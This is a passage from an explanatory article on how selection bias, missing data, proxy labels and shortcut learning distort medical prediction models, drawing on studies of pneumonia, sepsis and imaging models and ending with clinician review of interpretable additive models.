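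A model trained only on patients with known outcomes probably overestimates the chance of recovery. One such model had an AUROC of 0.882 on patients with known outcomes. For patients with unknown outcomes, its estimates of recovery differed by an average of 0.41 from those of experts who had reviewed each case, and they were generally higher. Counting every unknown outcome as a failure to recover makes a model underestimate the chance of recovery, because it then mostly learns when doctors tended to stop treatment. Its low scores could encourage doctors to stop treatment again.

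Shen and colleagues also trained versions that learned from the experts' estimates. The version that followed the experts most closely cut the average difference to 0.053 and had almost the same AUROC, 0.884, but its Brier score on patients with known outcomes worsened from 0.116 to 0.407. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. Predicting a 68% chance for every one of those patients would have scored about 0.22. The experts' estimates can't be treated as the truth either, because the experts may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment.

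Finally, research databases leave out people who do not agree to take part. UK Biobank, a large British research database, invited nine million people, and 5.5% took part. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, these volunteers were healthier and better educated than the general population, so the database makes disease look rarer than it is. When researchers later weighted the volunteers to match the invited population, they found that nearly all the associations they checked had been biased, and some changed sign.

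### Blanks in the chart

Patients who are in the data can still have measurements missing. Informative missingness means that the absence of a measurement is related to how ill the patient is. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, a code for "not measured or assumed normal". Caruana and colleagues noticed that nobody had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so staff had apparently entered 0 for every patient in that range. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea, and the model lowered their predicted risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy.

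These zeros improved predictions on the old records but could mislead a hospital with different habits. If monitors recorded every pulse, a patient with a heart rate of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no examples, and Caruana and colleagues could not say what risk it should predict. The urea pattern is more dangerous because a severely ill patient whom staff had not had time to test would get the same reduction in predicted risk as someone who looked too well to need the test.

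A common remedy for a missing measurement is to fill in a normal value. *Potential source of bias in AI models* warns that this probably introduces bias, and cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 prediction tools did not account for missing data. Imputation, a more careful approach, estimates the missing value from similar patients who had the test. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) shows that imputation can preserve the error and make it harder to see.

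Delord used 11,362 intensive care stays. In 50.6% of them, staff tested within the first 24 hours for lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Of the patients tested, 18.4% died in the hospital, compared with 10.3% of the rest. Delord fitted a model to the tested patients to predict hospital death from age, heart rate, level of consciousness and routine blood tests, but not lactate. For the untested patients, the model predicted a death rate of 12.3%, about two percentage points too high (95% interval, 0.75 to 3.17).

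Adding lactate to the model and imputing the missing values left an error of 2.00 points. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. For an untested patient with features x, the model with imputed lactate averages over the values z that lactate might have had:

Σ P(death | x, z, tested) · P(z | x, tested) = P(death | x, tested)

Imputation fills in lactate for a patient whom nobody suspected of being in shock, using values from patients who were suspected of it. The result is the risk of a tested patient with the same features, which the model without lactate also estimates.

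If doctors order the test only in response to features already in the model, tested and untested patients with the same features have the same risk, so selective testing causes no bias. In Delord's simulations, such testing produced practically no error. When the simulated doctors responded to signs outside the model, its predictions for untested patients were about five points too high. Mechanical ventilation was probably one such sign in the real data, since 78.1% of patients with a lactate result were on a ventilator, compared with 44.1% of the rest.

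A hospital can check for the problem without knowing the missing values, by comparing predicted and observed deaths among untested patients. Delord recommends recalibrating the model separately for tested and untested patients, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between the two groups.

### Reweighting

If developers know how their sample differs from the target population, meaning the people on whom staff will use the model, they can count some patients more heavily than others. Suppose a model's error rate is 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B. A sample that is 80% A and 20% B will show an overall error of 0.14. If the target population is split evenly, the error there will be 0.20. The weight for each group is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted error is then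 correct:

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

The calculation requires the groups' shares of the target population but no outcomes from it.

Learoyd and colleagues corrected their Covid-19 analysis with weights of this kind. Based on the national figures, each White survivor in the hospital data represented about 794 people and each Black survivor about 420. Weighting raised the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death among Black patients with that among White patients, from 0.63 to 1.06. Black patients no longer appeared to be at lower risk, but the interval of 0.56 to 2.00 is too wide to show whether their risk was higher. The team had assumed that 90% of people who died of Covid-19 had reached a hospital. The share in London was 72% to 82%, and allowing for this barely changed the result.

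Reweighting changes how much each patient counts but adds no information to the chart, so it would not restore the missing diagnoses that Zink and colleagues found. It also fails if the groups do not capture every reason why people are in the sample. Suppose the error in group B is 0.20 for insured patients and 0.60 for uninsured patients. If 75% of group B in the sample is insured, its error there is 0.30, as before. If only half of group B in the target population is insured, its error in that population is 0.40, and the overall error is 0.25. A developer who weighted only by A and B would still report an overall error of 0.20.

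### A worst-case estimate

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) addresses cases where developers know some causes of selection but not others. Its motivating example is the first Epic sepsis model, which was trained on data from three health systems before its national rollout. The paper estimates an upper limit on the model's average error in the target population.

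Let K be the causes of selection that developers know and can observe in both the sample and the target population. Let H be the remaining causes, X the model's features, Y the outcome, and S = 1 the condition that a patient is in the sample. The bound is

target error ≤ sample average of [w × φ × error]

w = p(K) / p(K | S = 1)

φ = max over h of p(X, Y | h, K, S = 1) / p(X, Y | K, S = 1)

The factor w is the ordinary weight from the previous example, and φ covers the causes that developers could not weight for. For each combination of features and outcome, φ is the highest frequency the combination could have at any value of the remaining causes, divided by its frequency in the sample.

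In the invented example, K is the group (A or B) and H is insurance. Suppose the model makes only one kind of mistake and insurance makes no difference in group A. Then φ for mistakes is 0.60/0.30 = 2 in group B and 1 in group A. The bound is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35, which would be the error if everyone in group B were uninsured. The true error is 0.25. With several kinds of mistake, the bound can be looser because the method uses the worst case for each kind separately.

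The proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed a maximum. In the target population, the frequency of a given combination of features and outcome is an average over the values of H, so replacing that average with the largest value cannot lower the estimate.

The method has two main assumptions. Conditional independence means that, given all the causes of selection, a patient's features and outcome don't depend on whether the patient is in the sample. Common support means that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of being in the sample. Developers also need the mean and variance of the other variables in the target population, which censuses and registries often publish. The method uses these statistics to guess which variables belong in H, by finding those that the weights must depend on for the sample's averages to match the population's.

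Liu and colleagues measured error as log loss, which is larger when the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. On simulated data, the bound held in 90% of tests, while the best established weighting method gave a high enough estimate in only 50%. They then took 255,612 All of Us participants as the target population and drew skewed samples from it, with selection depending on factors such as income and insurance. The bound held in 97% of those tests, compared with 82% for weighting by the known causes of selection alone.

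On average in All of Us, the safer bound was 0.06 too high, while weighting by the known causes was only 0.01 too low. The bound is therefore more useful for ruling out an unexpectedly high error than for estimating the error. The team kept only tasks in which the true error rose by at least 0.03, so the results do not show how often the bound would raise a false alarm when selection increases the error little or not at all.

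To test the method on real selection, the researchers treated MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston hospital database, as the skewed sample and All of Us as the target. For models predicting high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes, the estimated rise in error was close to the true one. The method also predicted a rise in error for a model of death within eight hours, but the researchers could not check this because All of Us has no matching data.

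All of Us is an imperfect target. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* points out that its participants are volunteers, not a random sample of Americans. A model that predicts death within hours would also be used on inpatients, so inpatients at other hospitals would be a more natural comparison than a general volunteer cohort.

### Groups with no records

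Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the data. If the sample contained nobody from group B, the group's weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. The measured error would be 0.10, but the true error could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues' bound would not apply either, because it requires common support.

A group that is almost absent causes nearly as much trouble as one that is missing entirely. If 2 of 1,000 patients in the sample belonged to group B, each would have a weight of 250, and a mistake about one of them would raise the estimated error by 0.25. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, a study of a research database at UCLA, notes that the most extreme weights can have a large effect on its results. Liu and colleagues found that the weights in their All of Us tests were so uneven that 1,000 patients provided about as much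 information as 38 equally weighted ones. They also found that the bound could be too low with small samples.

The Pittsburgh pneumonia data cover only inpatients, so no weighting could show how a model would perform on patients whom doctors had judged well enough to send home. Developers with such data have to collect records from the missing group, as the team behind the Pneumonia Severity Index did, or prevent the model from scoring those patients.

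## Outcome labels and shortcuts that teach the wrong thing

Even a dataset that included every patient and every measurement could teach a model the wrong thing. Developers often train models on a proxy label, a quantity that is easy to collect, in place of the outcome they care about. A model can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical link to the disease. These faults need not lower the model's measured accuracy, because the patients held back for testing usually have the same faulty labels and shortcuts.

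### Sepsis by billing code

Hospitals assign a code to each diagnosis when they bill for a stay, and researchers can easily collect millions of these codes. Epic used them to label sepsis cases for the first version of its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the physician Karandeep Singh says that departments and hospitals bill differently, so the codes do not identify sepsis reliably. He also says that Epic set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognize sepsis, and its training data count a case that everyone missed as a patient without sepsis.

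Billing codes can miss many sepsis cases. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, compared billing codes with chart review at ten German hospitals. Study doctors read 10,334 charts from 2015 to 2017 and found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, an older term for sepsis with failing organs. Only 30.7% of these cases had the right code. Severe sepsis occurred in 3.3% of all hospital cases, so a dataset labeled by codes would miss about 23 of the 33 cases expected among 1,000 patients. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records* cites a similar gap under newer criteria, with sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients by chart review and 1.0% by code.

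The uncoded cases also differ from the coded ones. Doctors had written the word "sepsis" in only about half of the charts. Coders recorded severe sepsis in 56.2% of those charts and in 5.5% of the rest. One reason, according to *Sepsis in silico*, is that coders can overlook a case when the doctor names only the infection. Coded patients were also more severely ill, and 37.6% of them needed renal replacement therapy, compared with 11.0% of uncoded patients. A model trained on these codes would mostly learn what sepsis looks like once it is severe and the doctors have named it. Many of the milder cases, where a warning might help more, would be labelled as not having sepsis.

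Chart review exposes bad labels, but reviewing a simple random sample is slow. Reviewers would expect to find only about five missed cases in 200 randomly chosen uncoded charts. Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of charts from patients with and without intensive care and from long and short stays, then weighted the results to match the hospitals' real mix. Their reviewers could not avoid seeing codes that appeared in the medical notes, which may have made the codes look somewhat more accurate than they were.

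### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Clinical criteria are a better basis for a label than billing codes, but there are several sets to choose from. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice matters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained the second version of the Epic model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, with the Sepsis-3 definition as the label. They then ran the model on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 in silent mode, without showing staff its output, and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

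Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires a suspected infection and organ failure. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for federal quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation and organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases, requires organ failure and a sustained course of antibiotics.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
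|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns apply to an alert threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. The model's AUPRC was about 8 times that value for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event.

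No definition of sepsis is best on every measure. The model ranked patients most accurately and gave the longest warning under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts about two and a half times as many patients as septic. The definitions also identify different patients. Among the 135,163 emergency visits that did not end in admission, 374 met Sepsis-3 and only 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event. Because nearly all of these visits were without sepsis, they probably account for much of the high overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

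A definition that suits research may also set the onset of sepsis too late for treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (95% interval, 5.3 to 8.8). If that holds more widely, a model that warns of Sepsis-3 3.4 hours ahead often does so after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. However, the survey used only eight cases, and the clinicians may have suspected sepsis sooner in a vignette than they would on a busy ward.

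### Spending as a measure of illness

The best-known case of a misleading proxy label comes from outside the hospital ward. US health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

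The algorithm treated Black and White patients alike when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care Black patients receive. The algorithm did not use race, so removing race from its features could not have solved the problem.

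The researchers simulated the hospital replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting spending, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

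The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A count of recorded chronic conditions is also a proxy and can also understate need. The All of Us survey answers showed that charts omit more illnesses for people with poor access to care.

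Researchers have since looked for ways to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' data, which developers can calculate for each candidate label. Among high-risk patients, the difference in this measure between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost and indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites a theoretical result that dropping certain features can improve predictions of the true outcome, but notes that the result does not identify those features.

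*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is well measured and predictable. The fault appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues took patients with the same score and compared how ill they were, using measures the program had not been trained to predict, including blood pressure and blood sugar. A hospital could do the same for a sepsis score by comparing organ failure across groups of patients with equal scores.

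US regulators may now have less power to act on such a finding. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programs. The health department no longer uses disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to determine discrimination under that law. The spending program had unequal effects but did not use race.

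### When a model reads the doctor's suspicion

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis, and that doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them and for 60 patients without sepsis. A program that only checked for an antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94% and an AUROC of 0.87. It would be useless as an early warning, because it would respond only after a doctor had acted.

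The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a feature. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan by changing which of its predictions counted.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
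| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, a doctor placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the model still gets credit in the second row for many cases that staff had already spotted. Counting only predictions made before a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that the data the model relies on "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

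Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay. A median of 22 clinical orders had accumulated by the time of the first suspicious order, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction was therefore hard for both models, but the Epic model's larger fall suggests a shortcut. Removing the suspect features barely reduced performance before the criteria were met and slightly improved it before any order.

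The method may also have slightly understated the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the evaluation period. A patient who never received a suspicious order had until discharge to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis often had only a few hours. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

Epic replied, in Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Such benefits are possible even if the model mostly follows doctors' suspicions, since an alert might speed up a nurse or pharmacist after the doctor has placed the first order. But they would not show that the model finds patients whom nobody suspects.

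The second version of the model does much better on this test. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. Dutta and colleagues saw no fall under Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. This version still uses medications and procedures as features, and each hospital trains it on local data, so a good result at one hospital may not hold at another.

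Shortcuts can be hard to recognize because they look medically sensible. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* lists antibiotics among the 20 most important features of a model that predicts sepsis four hours ahead, and counts their link to the Sepsis-3 definition as a sign that the model is interpretable. The link exists because researchers use doctors' antibiotic orders to help identify Sepsis-3 in records, so a model that uses the orders is predicting the label partly from data used to assign it.

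### Hospitals, scanners and chest drains in images

A chest X-ray also contains traces of where and how staff took it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Networks could identify the institution from the image almost perfectly, and pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Predicting pneumonia from the institution alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

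The scanner can be a shortcut too. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then built a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age and on hospital details such as the scanner model. The AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance.

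Treatment devices create a more dangerous shortcut, because they mark patients whom doctors have already treated. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.94 when the positive images contained a drain but 0.77 when they did not, so it performed worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

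The same problem recurred on a larger scale during the Covid-19 pandemic, because many developers took their Covid-19 images from one source and their comparison images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such models were nearly perfect on images from familiar sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The models relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers at the edge of the image.

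More recent work suggests that the problem is common. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, examined 13 datasets that included X-rays, CT scans, ECGs and discharge summaries. They estimated that shortcuts arising from how hospitals collected the data inflated measured performance by up to 20% on average. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer, and reached an AUROC of 0.73. A knee joint is unlikely to show this, so the networks had probably picked up other differences between patients and clinics.

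Comparing subgroups is another way to find shortcuts, since a model that relies on one will do worse for patients who lack it. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites an audit of image models that found performance gaps by age, sex or race in nearly all of them. A gap by race does not prove a shortcut, because poor image quality or too few training examples can also cause a gap. At the paper's figure of 2 to 15 minutes per medical image, experts would need 33 to 250 hours to label 1,000 images for the comparison, and small subgroups require even more images.

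### Changing only the patient's description

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of which reflects unequal care, so they could reproduce that inequality even if no one chose a bad label. Researchers usually cannot inspect the training text, but they can check for this by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's demographic details.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions, one with no demographic description and 31 that placed the patient in a particular group. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having a low or middle income. They also directed patients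 described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors judged necessary.

The income pattern looks like a copy of past care, since wealthier patients tend to get more scans, but the race pattern does not. Ellenbogen and colleagues found that Black emergency patients had lower odds of getting tests, whereas the language models tended to escalate care for patients described as Black. The models may have learned stereotypes about who is seriously ill, or training meant to make them cautious about disadvantaged groups may have gone too far. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

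Some differences in advice may be justified. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who could have recovered at home if they had housing. The experiment therefore needs doctors' judgments of each case, which Omar and colleagues collected. It also needs repeated runs, because a language model's advice can vary even when the case stays the same, and researchers need to know by how much.

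Patient characteristics can also affect a model's advice when the prompt doesn't state them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors or uncertain language. The models changed some of their treatment recommendations and more often advised patients to manage at home. Deleting race, sex and income from a hospital's prompts would therefore not be enough to prevent this effect, because a note can still show that a patient has difficulty writing English.

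## Clinicians checking what a model has learned

A doctor who can see what a model has learned may recognize faults that tests on held-back records miss, as the Pittsburgh doctors did when a rule learner found the asthma pattern. Reviewing a whole model this way requires it to be intelligible, meaning that a person can directly read the effect it has learned for each feature. A large neural network combines its features in too many ways to be read like this.

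### Reading an additive model

The generalized additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records has the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and β0 is the baseline. Each fj is a curve for one feature, and each fij is a grid for two features whose effects depend on each other. To score a patient, the program looks up one number on every curve and grid, adds them all to the baseline and converts the total back to a probability:

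p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 grids. Each grid combines two features, and the program chose the 10 pairs from 1,035 possible ones. One grid combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest.

A clinician can read the age term from a curve that plots age against the amount it adds to the log odds. The curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10% (log odds of −2.2) and a patient's other terms sum to zero, the predicted risk is about 8% at age 40 and about 14% at age 86.

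Anyone reading the curve also needs to know how much data supports each part of it. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew bars to show how much the curve varied. The predicted risk drops after age 100, but the bars there are wide and the patients few, so the drop is probably noise. A small jump at 67 has narrow bars and may be real. The team suggests that it occurs because retirement changed people's insurance or their willingness to seek care.

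Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on the two tasks the team tested. The table gives the AUROC for each method. A random forest averages many decision trees, while boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
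| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.857 | 0.783 |

Lengerich and colleagues also found that additive models were about as accurate as neural networks on the pneumonia records. Both tasks use tables of measurements and diagnoses, so these results may not apply to scans or free text.

### A review from start to finish

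A review starts with a list of every relationship the model has learned. The reviewers mark each one that contradicts medical knowledge and look for a cause in how hospitals treated the patients or recorded their data. They then keep, remove or change the relationship and test the model again.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, recorded how long it took to check a model at University Hospital Münster in Germany. The additive model predicted which patients leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of 15,589 stays. The data had 1,423 features, too many to review, so a program first selected 80 curves and 5 grids. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 in four hours, about three minutes per curve or grid.

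The reviewers agreed beforehand on what counted as a problem, and they found one in 33 of the 85 terms. They could not interpret 17 terms, judged that 13 contradicted medical knowledge, and judged that 8 reflected how staff collected the data. Some terms had more than one problem. The reviewers removed 18 of the 33 terms and kept the other 15, mostly because the problem affected few patients.

The reviewers' most useful discovery was that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting time, so five curves learned from older results no longer applied. They noticed the change in histograms shown beside the curves. Nobody had raised it before the review.

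None of the 85 terms appeared to reproduce unequal care, but that is weak evidence of fairness. Sex was not among the selected features, and a curve for a blood test cannot show whether two groups with the same result received different treatment. A better check is to compare the health of patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer's team did.

Redrawing a term is easier with software that shows the effects immediately. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets a user drag, flatten or smooth a curve while it recalculates accuracy. It also lists the features that set the affected patients apart, so the user can see, for example, that an edit for people over 100 mostly affects women. The program records every edit and lets the user undo it.

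A physician on the team used GAM Changer on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis. The risk curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Predicted risk also fell as blood pressure dropped far below normal for the child's age. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the physician raised the curve anyway because a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they would instead prioritize avoiding false positives in prostate cancer screening, where these do more harm.

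The review probably did little more for the Münster model than undo a bad addition. When retested, the model had an AUROC of 0.680, up from 0.646 before the review, but it had scored 0.681 before the developers added the five grids, all of which the reviewers removed. On AUPRC, the team's main measure, the model scored 0.113 before the review and 0.119 after it, compared with 0.130 for the 80 curves alone. These differences are no larger than the spread of about 0.02 between repeated fits.

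### Repairing the asthma term

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining is the simplest repair, but the model can then assign part of the asthma effect to correlated features. Suppose a model gives asthma a term of −0.22, which matches the 20% reduction in the odds of death that Lengerich and colleagues measured, and gives wheezing no effect. Suppose also that 40% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of other patients. Without the asthma feature, the retrained model will give wheezing a term of roughly (0.40 − 0.05) × −0.22, or −0.08. All wheezing patients will then receive about a third of the false reduction, including those without asthma, who were previously unaffected. The error would also be harder for a reviewer to spot because the model no longer has an asthma term.

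Retraining without the asthma patients prevents this transfer, but the model then gives a patient with asthma the same risk as a similar patient without it. The hospital must either accept that estimate or stop the model from scoring patients with asthma. Developers would also have to exclude patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain from training if treatment explains those patterns too.

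Changing the asthma term after training does not affect the model's other curves. Wang and colleagues set it to zero in the pneumonia model and call the edit conservative because asthma may well raise the risk. Zero can be far too low, as in the invented asthma group, where the recorded risk is 6.25% and the untreated risk is 30%. For an otherwise average patient, the fitted term would be about −0.6. Setting it to zero raises the predicted risk to the average of about 11%, but the correct term for a patient sent home untreated would be about +1.26. The records do not contain that number, so a clinician would have to estimate it or take it from a trial.

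Setting the asthma term to zero may not remove the whole false effect. The usual fitting method improves each curve a little in turn, which divides a shared effect among correlated features. Part of the apparent benefit of asthma may therefore be in the curve for wheezing, which this edit does not change.

Caruana and colleagues also mention relabeling every asthma patient as having died, which would replace a falsely low risk with a falsely high one. Retesting on held-back patients cannot show which of these repairs is best, because correcting the asthma term may lower the measured accuracy.

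### Tests for jumps and reversals

A reviewer scrolling through dozens of curves can overlook a small step. Lengerich and colleagues developed two statistical tests for detecting the shapes that treatment thresholds tend to leave in a curve. They fit the curves with decision trees, so each curve is a series of steps. Smoother fitting methods can round off the steps that a reviewer needs to see.

To test for a jump, the program replaces one step with a straight line between the neighboring thresholds and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. It then calculates how much better the original curve fits the patients' outcomes:

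T = log P(outcomes | curve with jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with straight line)

Suppose 30 of 100 patients just below a threshold die, and 10 of 100 just above it. The curve with the jump puts their risks at 30% and 10%, while the straight line puts everyone's at about 20%. T is then about 6.5, so the outcomes are about 650 times as probable under the curve with the jump as under the straight line. With only 10 patients on each side, and 3 deaths below the threshold and 1 above, T is 0.65 and the outcomes are less than twice as probable. The program repeats the calculation on resampled data to show how uncertain T is.

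The test for reversals uses the slope around each threshold, where t is the position of a threshold and y is the value of the curve there:

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The program looks for places where the slope changes from positive to negative, meaning that risk rises and then falls. It ignores curves that fall and then rise, because the low point is usually the healthy range. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has both shapes. Its low point, at about 1 milligram per deciliter, is normal, so the program flags only the peak at about 3.5.

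Neither test could have found the asthma pattern. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its term has only two values and cannot show a reversal or a jump between neighboring thresholds. Reviewers still have to check such features themselves.

A flagged shape should also be investigated before anyone edits it. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumped between ages 86 and 87, and Wang and colleagues smoothed the curve from 81 to 87 so that patients just below the jump would not miss care. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be an artifact. If doctors do treat them differently, smoothing makes the model safer but also hides a problem with the hospital's care.

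### Where reviewers go wrong

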